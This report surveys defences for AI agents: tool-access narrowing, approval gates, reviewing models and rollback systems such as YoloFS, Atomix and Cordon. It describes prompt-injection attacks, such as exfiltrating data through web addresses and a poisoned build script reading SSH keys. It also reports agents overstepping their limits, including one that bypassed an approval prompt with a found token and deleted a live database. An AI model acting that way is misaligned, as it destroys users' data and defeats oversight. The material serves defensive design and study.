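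### Narrowing access while the agent works

Other systems change which tools an agent can use as its task proceeds. Parkinson and colleagues list several, including Progent, which applies written policies to tool calls, and Conseca, which generates a policy for each task. AgenTRIM, from Fujitsu, is among the better tested.

Before the agent starts work, AgenTRIM examines its code and runs its tools to find out what they really do. It labels tools that change something as high-risk and tools that only read as low-risk. At each step the agent proposes a set of tools *S*, and software decides which tools *T* it may use:

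- If *S* contains only low-risk tools, *T* is all the low-risk tools.
- If *S* contains only high-risk tools, *T* is exactly *S*.
- If *S* contains both, *T* is all the low-risk tools, and the high-risk ones have to wait for a later step.

A separate model then judges each high-risk call. It sees a short summary of progress on the task but not the agent's reasoning.

Betser and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and 629 attacked versions of them, with GPT-4o as the agent. The attack success rate fell from 24.3 to 2.3 per cent. The agent completed 77.1 per cent of ordinary tasks, up from 71.1 per cent, apparently because the progress summaries kept it from repeating itself. Each task took about 1.8 times as long and cost about twice as much.

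Most of the attacks that still succeeded used the same instruction, which told the agent to visit a web page. AgenTRIM classifies this as reading, and therefore as low-risk. But a web address can carry stolen data, as EchoLeak showed, so a company with private data in the agent's context should label web requests high-risk. The judge is also vulnerable, because it relies on a summary of tool results that an attacker may have written.

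The starting figure of 24.3 per cent also comes from an old model. In *ATrust* (2026), attacks on undefended agents in AgentDojo succeeded 46.7 per cent of the time with GPT-4o but 8.3 per cent with the newer Kimi-K2.5. AgenTRIM has less to prevent when the model itself resists these attacks. The benchmark may also overstate such models' resistance, because its attacks are mostly fixed texts that the models' developers could have trained against.

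Risk-aware causal gating, the method by Iyer and Babu that hides dangerous tools, works from a description of what each tool needs and produces. The software looks for a route to the goal and gives each route π a score, where lower is better:

score(π) = Σ *c* + λ Σ risk

Each step scores *c* + λ × risk, where *c* = 1 and λ reflects how cautious the company wants to be. The risk is 0 for reading, 1 for a reversible change and 4 for an irreversible or outside action. At the default λ = 2, one irreversible step scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the software would choose a route of eight read-only steps, which scores 8, over that single step. If the task requires sending mail, the mail tool stays hidden until a trusted check has confirmed the recipient.

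On the researchers' own benchmark with seven commercially hosted models, no injected instruction got an agent to use a hidden high-risk tool, and agents still finished tasks that needed such tools. The protection failed when the injected text could forge the confirmation. The method also does not check what the agent does with a tool once it appears, so an attacker who waits for the mail tool can still try to change the recipient.

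PAuth, the replacement for OAuth that Sharma and colleagues propose, checks exactly that. The user's request goes to every service involved, and each service uses a language model to work out which call it should expect. Asked to pay a quarter of the user's Citi balance from a Chase account, Chase expects

transfer(user's account, Citi, balance / 4)

Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. Chase asks the user to approve a payment of $101 or a payment to a different recipient.

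The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that deviated from those tasks, such as by changing a recipient or skipping a budget check. It blocked all 634 calls and allowed every task once its wording was complete. Running the language model cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, which each service pays separately. The researchers acknowledge that their tasks were mostly clear and self-contained, which makes them easier to translate. Services would also have to change their software or sit behind a trusted gateway. Each service receives the full text of the request, so a bank may learn what its customer was buying and why.

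Elastic least privilege, by Parkinson and colleagues, is still a proposal. They illustrate it with a worked example and leave open how well it would work in practice. The agent pays for temporary extra access from a budget that refills over time. The price rises as a session approaches a forbidden combination. If *φ* is the share of that combination already present, the price is multiplied by

*s* = 1 / (1 − *φ*)

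One such combination is close to Willison's three conditions for a leak: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. The multiplier is 1.5 when one of the three is present and 3 when two are. The agent can't get the third at all. Giving access back doesn't reset the count, because the agent retains what it read.

Under this proposal, a mail assistant that opens the inbox takes in untrusted text and sensitive data at once, so it can't send anything for the rest of the session. The proposal's penalty for excess access works well for a coding agent, but a mail assistant still needs something like FIDES's variables.

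### "Nobody knows in advance what a task needs"

All of these designs require someone, or some software, to say what a task needs before the agent has done it. Critics can reasonably doubt that this is possible. Costa and colleagues provide a precise way to put the doubt. Let *A*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the agent finds data *d*. The task is "data independent" if at least one sequence works whatever the agent finds:

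⋂ *A*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible *d*

Sending a fixed notice to a named colleague is data independent, but "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" depends on what the list contains, which might call for a payment, a phone call or a deleted file. The critics are right about requests of the second kind, where writing the scope more carefully will not help.

Sharma and colleagues reply that vague requests and excessive access are separate problems. The request "Transfer exactly $100 to Bob" is clear, but OAuth still grants permission to transfer any amount to anyone. In their tests, 71 of 100 tasks went through as originally worded without a question to the user. The other 29 left something out, such as the new amount of a rent payment, or pointed to instructions stored elsewhere. Real requests are probably vaguer than benchmark tasks, so the share that needs no question is likely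 to be lower in an office.

Narrow access also has operational drawbacks. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) notes that it requires systems to manage the tokens and can complicate workflows, and that a mistake in a policy can either break the agent or create a vulnerability.

A company can limit a task without predicting everything the agent will do. It can't know in advance which pages an agent will need to delete while tidying the wiki, but a cap of 50 deletions an hour is enough for most tidying. An agent summarizing emails doesn't need permission to delete them, whichever ones it draws on. Limits on amount, time and destination often work even when the company can't list the exact objects a task will involve. When a task needs more access than its limits allow, OpenAI advises pausing it and asking for a decision instead of quietly widening the access. How well that works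 depends on who answers and how often the agent asks.

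## Approval before write actions

An approval gate holds an action until a person or system other than the agent approves or rejects it. It suits actions that the agent needs to be able to take but that could do serious harm if they are wrong, such as emailing a customer or deleting a folder. A gate is useless if the agent can bypass it, and nearly useless if the reviewer approves requests without reading them.

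### How a gate works

Suppose the office assistant decides to delete 340 old wiki pages. With a gate at the wiki, the request would go like this:

1. The agent proposes the deletion as an ordinary tool call.
2. Software outside the agent holds the call and works out its effect: which pages would go, how many, and whether the wiki could restore them.
3. A reviewer sees that effect and approves or rejects it.
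4. If the reviewer approves, the software records the exact action, including the list of 340 pages.
5. Just before the deletion runs, the software compares the call with the record. If anything has changed, the approval no longer counts and the software asks again.

An approval covers only what the reviewer saw. If the reviewer approves a search pattern, such as "all pages untouched since 2022", the pattern might match more pages by the time the deletion runs.

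Jarmak distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection while leaving the action possible. An approval prompt in the harness is only advisory if the agent can send its own web request with a token it found, as the PocketOS agent did. The gate therefore belongs at the service that carries out the action, or it should control access to the only credential that service accepts. In OpenAI's invoice example, an independent gate would let routine invoices through and stop the subscription renewal. Attackers can sometimes defeat an approval step, so the agent's access should still be narrow.

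### Which actions to gate

A workable rule is to ask for approval if an action meets any of these conditions:

- Nobody could reverse it, or only at great cost.
- It would bring the number of records changed in the task above a set limit, say 20.
- It would send data outside the organisation.

The limit on changes without approval has to apply to the whole task, because otherwise an agent that edits 300 pages one at a time never reaches it. An action should count as reversible only if its consequences can also be undone. If an agent puts the wrong bank details for a supplier on a wiki page, anyone can correct the page, but that doesn't recover payments already sent to the wrong account.

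| Action by the office assistant | Reversible? | Records | Leaves the company? | Gate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a typo on one page | Yes | 1 | No | No |
| Change a heading on 300 pages | Yes | 300 | No | Yes |
| Email a customer | No | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Change a supplier's bank details | The page, but not the payments | 1 | No | Yes |
| Alter Friday's payment workflow | The setting, but not the payments | 1 | No | Yes |
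| Open a file of passwords | No | 1 | No | Yes |

The last row is a read, and Zhong and colleagues argue for gating such reads because an agent cannot unread a secret.

A rule like this should produce few prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8 per cent of nearly a million sampled tool calls were irreversible. Claude judged each call individually. About half of the calls came from software engineering, so an agent that mostly sends mail would have a higher share of irreversible calls.

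Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies a similar rule in its "auto mode". According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reads and edits inside the project folder go ahead without review, while shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the machine need review. Anthropic exempts the edits because users can check them afterwards through version control. That works only for files the user has already committed, and some of the permanent losses in the 290-report study involved uncommitted work.

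### Gating commands and gating consequences

Many coding agents have instead asked the user to approve commands one at a time. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt lacked the information needed to judge the action. A few reports had both problems.

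In one of their examples, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace the word "hello" in a file outside the project folder. The approval prompt displayed a shell script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched for both the old and new words, but it didn't show that the effect was a one-word change to one file. The prompt also offered to stop asking about the editing command, so a user who wanted to get on with the job could have approved later edits to other files without seeing them. Short commands can be just as opaque, since "python3 setup.py" runs whatever that file contains.

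An approval prompt for a single action can also be clear and still mislead. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

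People seem to engage more when they have something meaningful to judge. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents. The comparison is imperfect, because users reject plans for reasons of taste as well as safety. Approving a plan also doesn't determine the exact commands the agent will run, so consequential commands still need their own approval.

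### Approval fatigue

Most commands are harmless, so a 97 per cent approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic tested carelessness more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. In each session, it replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

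People call this decline approval fatigue, but the starting point is just as bad, since even fresh reviewers missed five out of six dangerous commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing manual approval with its own automatic reviewer.

Many users respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, according to the same post. Anthropic's earlier study found that newer users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. They had apparently moved from checking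 each action to watching the work as a whole. Watching is a sensible way to catch an agent going in the wrong direction, but it would not have saved PocketOS's database, which an agent deleted in nine seconds.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

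| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The screening model passed all seven excess actions to the user, so every one that went ahead in that group had a person's approval. Fewer prompts did not make those people stricter. The rule-writers chose "ask" for 81 per cent of their rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was working, and then approved 67 per cent of the excess actions they saw. Yan added people to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, so that group's poor result is less reliable than one from a fully randomised comparison. Some participants may simply have wanted the extra help. Of those who approved every action, 88 per cent let the agent call the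 airport to confirm a flight.

### Two hundred prompts or six

Suppose the office assistant takes 200 actions a day that change or send something, mostly small wiki edits and replies to colleagues. The company could require approval for all 200, or only for external emails, bulk edits and workflow changes, which come to six on a typical day.

Replacing many conventional prompts with a few fuller ones would save time. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with a conventional prompt and 33.2 seconds with a fuller one. At those speeds, 200 conventional prompts a day would take 54 minutes, while six fuller ones would take a little over three minutes.

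Safety depends on what one assumes about attention. Let *c*₂₀₀ be the chance that a reviewer who gets 200 prompts rejects a harmful action, and *c*₆ the same chance for a reviewer who gets six. Let *g* be the share of harmful actions that fall into the gated classes. The narrower gate then stops more of them if

*g* × *c*₆ > *c*₂₀₀

Anthropic's test gives a rough value for *c*₂₀₀. If the reviewer catches 17 per cent during the first 50 prompts and 5 per cent during the other 150, the average is

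(50 × 0.17 + 150 × 0.05) / 200 = 0.08

This assumes that a harmful action is equally likely at any point and that the reviewer's attention does not recover during breaks. The table shows how large *g* must be under three assumptions.

| Assumption about attention | *c*₂₀₀ | *c*₆ | Six prompts stop more if *g* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never declines | 17% | 17% | 100%, which is impossible |
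| It declines as in Anthropic's test | 8% | 17% | 47% |
| It declines, and the six prompts are much clearer | 8% | 76% | 11% |

The 76 per cent comes from the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, where half of all requests were unsafe. Reviewers who expect unsafe requests that often are more alert than an employee who sees one a month, so the figure in practice is probably much lower.

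If attention never declines, gating every action stops at least as many harmful actions as gating six, and the case for six prompts depends on the time saved. Yan's study gives some support to that assumption, though 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. But the formula counts a spoiled wiki page and a leaked customer list as one harmful action each. The six prompts cover the actions that can't be undone, and the company can repair many of the other 194 if it has a reliable way to reverse them.

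### What a good prompt shows

A reviewer needs to know which objects the action affects, how many there are, where any data is going, and whether anyone can undo the result. For two of the office assistant's requests, that might look like this:

| | Uninformative prompt | Useful prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | A list of page codes | Supplier pages from 2019 to 2022, two of which the payment workflow uses |
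| Count | None | 340 pages |
| Destination | "Send report.csv" | To the auditor, outside the company; the file contains raw invoice rows |
| Can it be undone? | No information | Pages: yes, for 30 days. Email: no |

The facts in an approval prompt should come from the software that pauses the action for approval, not from the agent, which may be mistaken about what it is doing. The PocketOS agent, by its own account, had guessed that its deletion would affect only the test system. A prompt that repeated that guess would have made the deletion easier to approve.

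Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of an approval prompt matters. They divided 80 volunteers among four prompt designs and gave each volunteer 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Their own design, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact tool, file and recipient, and then states the combined effect in one sentence, with links to the recorded events behind it.

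| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Plus the exact arguments of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Plus the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged as a ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from arranging it well is uncertain, because the estimated difference between the ledger and the log ranges from about 20 points in the ledger's favour to 4 points against it. When the violation depended on a chain of several files, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with both the ledger and the log.

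To write the sentence about the combined effect, the software has to track where each file came from. It records every tool call, and each file the agent creates inherits the history of everything that went into it. If the record is incomplete, the software reports the effect as unknown, and in the stricter setting it blocks the action. In a separate test without human reviewers, the software detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. A reviewer would have had no warning about the rest, however well designed the prompt was.

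### A second person, a fixed policy or a reviewing model

The employee who gave the task is a convenient reviewer, but may share the misunderstanding that led to the bad request. A second reviewer is too expensive for routine work, but a company can require one for rare actions with large consequences, such as deleting a live database or signing a contract. If two reviewers each missed 24 per cent of unsafe requests independently, both would miss about 6 per cent. Real reviewers are not independent, because they read the same prompt and each may rely on the other to check it.

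A fixed policy suits decisions that never vary. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and its MCP servers. If a user forbids sending private keys to outside networks, for example, ConLeash turns this into a rule that no later approval can override. For other actions, the user approves a boundary, such as reading within one folder, and ConLeash asks again only when a call goes beyond it. This is safer than an "always allow" button for a whole tool, provided ConLeash classifies each call correctly. When Yan had a model sort tools into categories for a similar system, a "never" rule failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools it should have covered.

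*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. The commercial agents often left users to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that they could do little to inspect or control. None of the 21 proposals fully combined little work for the user, precisely defined rules and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

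A reviewing model is a separate model that judges the agent's proposed actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, it sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools return. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and withholds the returned text because it may contain an attacker's instructions. A quick first check is set to err towards blocking, and whatever it flags goes to a slower check that reasons before deciding. After a refusal, the agent looks for a safer method. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the software asks the user what to do.

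This system blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, but the sample is so small that the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but mistaken something the user had said for permission. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise overwriting the project's history.

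In the later study with 1,053 testers, the reviewing model blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. OpenAI offers a similar reviewer in Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer method for four of the seven, and only three reached a person. The reviewer also caught 90.3 per cent of synthetic cases of overreach, but Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee.

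Independent results are much worse. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files and cancelling jobs. The reviewers approved between 54 and 93 per cent of the actions outside the permitted scope. In one task, a user asked an agent to delete old experiment files, and the reviewer approved the agent's proposal to delete a colleague's files.

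The two sets of figures measure different things. Anthropic's testers and classifier saw commands that were plainly dangerous. In the independent test, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor anything the agent's tools had returned. Nobody had told the reviewer that the colleague's files were off limits. The researchers then added one statement of scope to each request, such as a limit to the user's own files in one project, and replayed the same actions:

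| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

A stronger reviewing model did not reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the reviewer, Claude Code's misses appeared to fall from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the model refused to give a verdict on every case that reached the second check, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Stating the scope also improved the agents' own proposals, with no out-of-scope actions in 384 fresh runs.

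This favours using a reviewing model for the many ordinary actions that a person would approve anyway, if the limits are written down. Where they are not, a person still has an advantage, because the employee knows who owns the files. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### The objection that gates defeat the purpose of an agent

People use agents to avoid doing work themselves, but having to approve write actions leaves them with some of it. A participant in a study of agent supervision said that if every step needed checking, "I'd rather do it myself." Trębacz and colleagues add that such friction also harms security, because users respond by turning the checks off.

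The objection is much stronger when every command needs approval than when only six actions a day do. For file changes, Zhong and colleagues also propose staging, which avoids interrupting the agent by holding its changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. The agent can work for an hour without an approval prompt, and the user then reviews what changed instead of guessing what a command might do.

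However, checking only at the end can waste a lot of work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, the source of the participant's complaint, found that people usually handle an agent's error by returning to where it began, correcting it and having the agent redo everything after it. They built a model that decides when to ask for confirmation by weighing the time a check takes against the expected time lost to redoing work. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.54 per cent less time with intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. The study measured lost time, not damage, but it suggests that a few well-placed checks can make an agent more useful on long tasks.

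Staging also can't help once an effect has left the company's systems. The office assistant's wiki edits can wait until the end of the day for review, but an email to a customer needs a decision before it is sent, and any request to open the password file needs one before access is granted.

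## Rollback and recovery

How much a company can recover after an agent's mistake depends on what kind of effect the mistake had and what the company saved beforehand.

### Three kinds of effect

An effect is reversible if someone can return the data exactly to its earlier state, as with an edit that is still staged. It is compensable if a second action can produce an acceptable state with known drawbacks. For example, a company can cancel a wrong order, but it may pay a fee and the supplier has still seen the order. An effect is irreversible if neither is possible, as when someone has read a secret or an email has been delivered.

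Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

- Somebody recorded the earlier state in full.
- The person or program doing the restoring already has the authority to write that state back.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

PocketOS did not meet the second condition until Railway restored its data two days later. A wrong price on a public website fails the third condition as soon as a customer orders at that price.

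The two researchers also gave 536 tools on 20 MCP servers draft labels for how far their effects can be undone. They put 333 in the class with no effect to undo, and 115 of the other 203 (57 per cent) in the irreversible class. Sufi then reviewed a sample with an AI assistant's help. He rated 148 tools and agreed with the draft on only 75. He rated 67 of the other 73 as harder to undo than the draft did. If the people who designed the classes disagree this often, a company should expect some wrong labels in its own list.

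Users may also expect an "undo" button to reverse more than it can. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes an undo screen that previews which of an agent's steps can be reversed and marks the ones that can't.

### GoEX, an early proposal

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed building undo into the software that runs an agent's actions. They argued that people can judge a result more easily than they can judge proposed code, so the agent would act first and the user would then keep or reverse the outcome. Where no undo existed, GoEX used "blast-radius confinement", such as letting an assistant read mail but not send it.

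GoEX offered two ways to undo a database change. In the first, a language model wrote a reverse operation for each action, and the software could test the pair on a small mock database. This method depends on the model getting the reverse operation right. GoEX recorded which reversals had worked, on the philosophy that the model could be "wrong at most once", but one error is enough to lose a database. In the second method, the database held the change in an open transaction until the user committed it or rolled it back. This guarantees the undo but can make other users wait. The newer systems described below rely on saved state or on reversals that developers write in advance.

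### YoloFS

The most developed version of staging for files is YoloFS, which Zhong and colleagues built after studying 290 reports of agents misusing files. It is a filesystem, the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files. Every command has to go through the filesystem to reach a file, so YoloFS doesn't need to guess what a command will do from its text. It works like this:

1. **Staged view.** The agent's commands run on a view of the whole disk. When a command changes a file, YoloFS writes the new version to a separate store and leaves the real file alone.
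2. **Journal.** YoloFS adds each change to a running record, including what was at that location before.
3. **Snapshot.** After each command, it marks the current point in the journal and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
4. **Return.** The agent can go back to any earlier snapshot. The abandoned changes stay in the journal, so the agent can also reverse a mistaken return.
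5. **Commit.** The user reviews the combined changes and either applies them to the real files or discards them. YoloFS refuses a commit that comes from the agent.
6. **Prompt before sensitive reads.** YoloFS pauses the read and asks the user first. The user can turn the answer into a rule for that file, which then applies to any command that tries to open it.

For a file at path *p*, the agent sees

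view(*p*) = staged(*p*) if the agent has changed *p*, and real(*p*) otherwise

A deletion is just a staged entry meaning "nothing here". Discarding the session removes the staged entries, and every real(*p*) is as it was.

Zhong and colleagues illustrate the design with an agent that runs "cargo build", the standard command for building a Rust program. The project uses an outside package that an attacker has altered. During the build, the package's script tries to read the user's SSH key, a secret file for logging in to other machines, and to change the user's shell start-up settings. An ordinary approval prompt would show only "cargo build".

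With YoloFS, the build starts without a prompt. When the script tries to open the key, YoloFS pauses it and shows the user the file's path and the attempted read, and the user refuses. The script's change to the shell settings goes into the staged view and never reaches the real settings file. After the command finishes, the agent gets a list containing the refused read and the altered settings file. It recognises the attack, returns to the snapshot from before the build and tries again with a different package. The user then reviews what remains and commits it.

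The outcome depends on the user's answer to that one prompt. YoloFS controls files but not network traffic, so if the user had allowed the read, the script could have sent the key to the attacker.

### How well YoloFS worked

The team tested Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a "formatter" that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks without being told to look for it.

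In the other three, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. One deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original, and the agent took this for normal behaviour. The deletion was still staged, so a user could have rejected it. But no real users took part, and a person who commits without reading would have lost the files. Approval fatigue can affect a review at the end of a session as well as prompts during it. The test projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easy to spot.

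A second test used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file:

| System | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

With YoloFS, Claude Code interrupted the user less than half as often and was no less successful. Codex interrupted just as rarely, because it runs commands in a sandbox and asks for permission only when a command has to leave the sandbox. However, commands inside the sandbox can still change the real project files, whereas YoloFS stages those changes too.

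The added delay is small. Read and write speeds for a large file were within 2 per cent of those of Ext4, a standard Linux filesystem, and taking more snapshots did not slow ordinary file operations. In a realistic session of work on the Linux kernel, the only noticeable delay was 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

YoloFS runs only on Linux. It covers only effects on files, so it could not have held back the web request that deleted PocketOS's database.

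### Soft deletion, point-in-time restore and branches

Databases have similar protections that predate AI agents. With soft deletion, the service marks a record as deleted and hides it, but erases it only after a waiting period, such as Railway's 48 hours. The period has to be longer than the company takes to notice a loss. If an agent deletes the invented company's wiki at six o'clock on a Friday evening, a 48-hour window closes at six on Sunday, before anyone is back at work. A seven-day window would leave staff most of the following week to restore it. The agent's token must not permit emptying the bin or shortening the wait. The wiki also needs a version history, because soft deletion does not protect a page that an agent overwrites.

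Point-in-time restore uses a full copy of the database and a log of every change since. To recover from a bad command at 14:03:10, an administrator loads the copy and replays the log up to 14:03:09. It is usually safer to do this in a separate database and copy the missing records back, because restoring over the live database would erase any orders customers placed after the mistake.

A database branch is a second version of a database that shares all unchanged data with the original, so creating one is quick even when the database is large. The agent works on the branch, a person checks the result, and the company then applies the same change to the live database. This form of staging protects the live data only if the agent's token gives access only to the branch. A branch made from live data also contains real customer records, which the agent could still leak.

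A database's ordinary rollback command can undo changes only while the transaction that made them is open. Waghmare and Sufi tested a widely available tool for SQLite, a small database program, and found that it committed every update before returning a result, so a rollback command sent afterwards had no open transaction to undo.

### Backups and recovery points

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't destroy it. Suppose the chance of losing the live database in a given year is 1 per cent, and the chance of losing the backup is also 1 per cent. If the two losses are independent, the chance of losing both is

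0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

If one token can delete both copies, and the agent uses it to wipe everything, the chance of losing both is close to 1 per cent again, so the second copy adds almost no protection. Jarmak advises putting the recovery path outside the "failure domain", the set of things that a single failure can take down. She warns that a recovery procedure can pass a company's tests and still depend on credentials whose theft would also destroy the recovery path.

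The backup needs its own account, with credentials stored where no agent can read them. The program that makes the copies should be able to add new ones but not delete old ones. Some storage services can also block all deletions until a fixed date, even by an administrator. A mirror that continuously copies the live data cannot replace a backup, because it copies deletions too. Somebody also has to practise restoring the data, because a backup can fail, as it did for the Swedish television series.

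The recovery point is the latest moment to which a company can restore its data. Everything after it is lost:

work lost = rate of work × working time since the last usable copy

Suppose employees make 30 edits an hour to the company's wiki from nine to five, and an agent deletes the wiki at four in the afternoon.

| Backup schedule | Last copy before the deletion | Edits lost |
|---|---|---|
| Every night at midnight | 16 hours earlier | 210 |
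| Every hour, on the half hour | 30 minutes earlier | 15 |
| Change log copied every two minutes | At most 2 minutes earlier | About 1 |

The first row counts only the seven working hours since nine o'clock. PocketOS's own recovery point was three months before the deletion.

Backups may not be usable if nobody notices the damage at once. If a company keeps daily copies for a week and finds a false wiki entry two weeks after it was added, every copy contains that entry. The company therefore has to keep some copies for longer than a poisoned entry is likely to go unnoticed.

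### Undoing actions in other companies' systems

A company can restore its own database but not an airline's or a bank's. To undo an agent's action in an outside system, it has to use a compensating transaction, a second action that offsets the first. The idea comes from a 1987 paper on "sagas" by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem. Each step of a long job has a matching compensation, and if a later step fails, software runs the compensations in reverse order. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that someone has to supply an inverse for every operation, and that when several agents act at once, undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others.

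*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) uses the example of an agent that books a holiday. The flight is refundable, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and the confirmation email can't be recalled. Atomix makes the bookings immediately but holds the email, returning only a notice to the agent that the email is queued. If every step succeeds, Atomix sends the email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

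To test this, the researchers made tasks fail in five different ways and counted how often an email that should not have gone out was sent anyway. Each method had 500 attempts:

| Method | Wrong emails sent |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after the fact | 400 |
| Returning the agent to a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |
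| Atomix, with email labelled correctly | 0 |

Atomix also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older techniques also scored zero, though they needed more code for each tool. The fourth row shows that when a label is wrong, the system sends the email at once and can't take it back. This matters because Waghmare and Sufi's labels often changed on review. Holding messages also can't guarantee that several succeed together. If a task ends with two emails and the second fails permanently, the first has already gone.

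*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back an agent's file changes and outside actions for a whole task. The file changes go into a shadow copy and the outside actions into an outbox, and software checks everything together before releasing any of it. In one example, a sandbox would allow a cleanup command because it stays inside the folder the agent may change. Cordon discards the staged deletions because their number exceeds a set limit.

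Cordon stopped the harmful effect in all 45 test workflows, compared with 14 for simplified versions of existing defences. The Cordon team wrote both the workflows and the simplified versions, so the gap may be smaller in practice. When a reviewer approved every request, the average task took 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval, instead of 25.6.

The same study shows the limits of using Git, the usual version-control program, to undo an agent's work. After a failed step, Git's restore command left a median of 73 differences in the files because it ignores new files that nobody has added to version control. The task could not continue correctly afterwards in any of the 15 trials, which covered five prepared failures. A more thorough Git cleanup let the task continue in 12 trials but missed changes to file permissions. Cordon restored everything in all 15 trials, taking a median of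 about four milliseconds. It can undo only changes that pass through it, and it records or blocks the effects of unsupported plug-ins.

### Why rewinding the agent can repeat the damage

Many agent products let a user return the agent to an earlier checkpoint. This restores the agent's context, and sometimes its files, but doesn't undo what it has done elsewhere. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays Bob $500 and then crashes. The harness restores it to a point before the payment, so it pays again. Banks normally catch repeats by checking the payment's reference number, and an ordinary program would resend the same number. The restored agent writes a new one, so the bank treats the repeat as a separate payment and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

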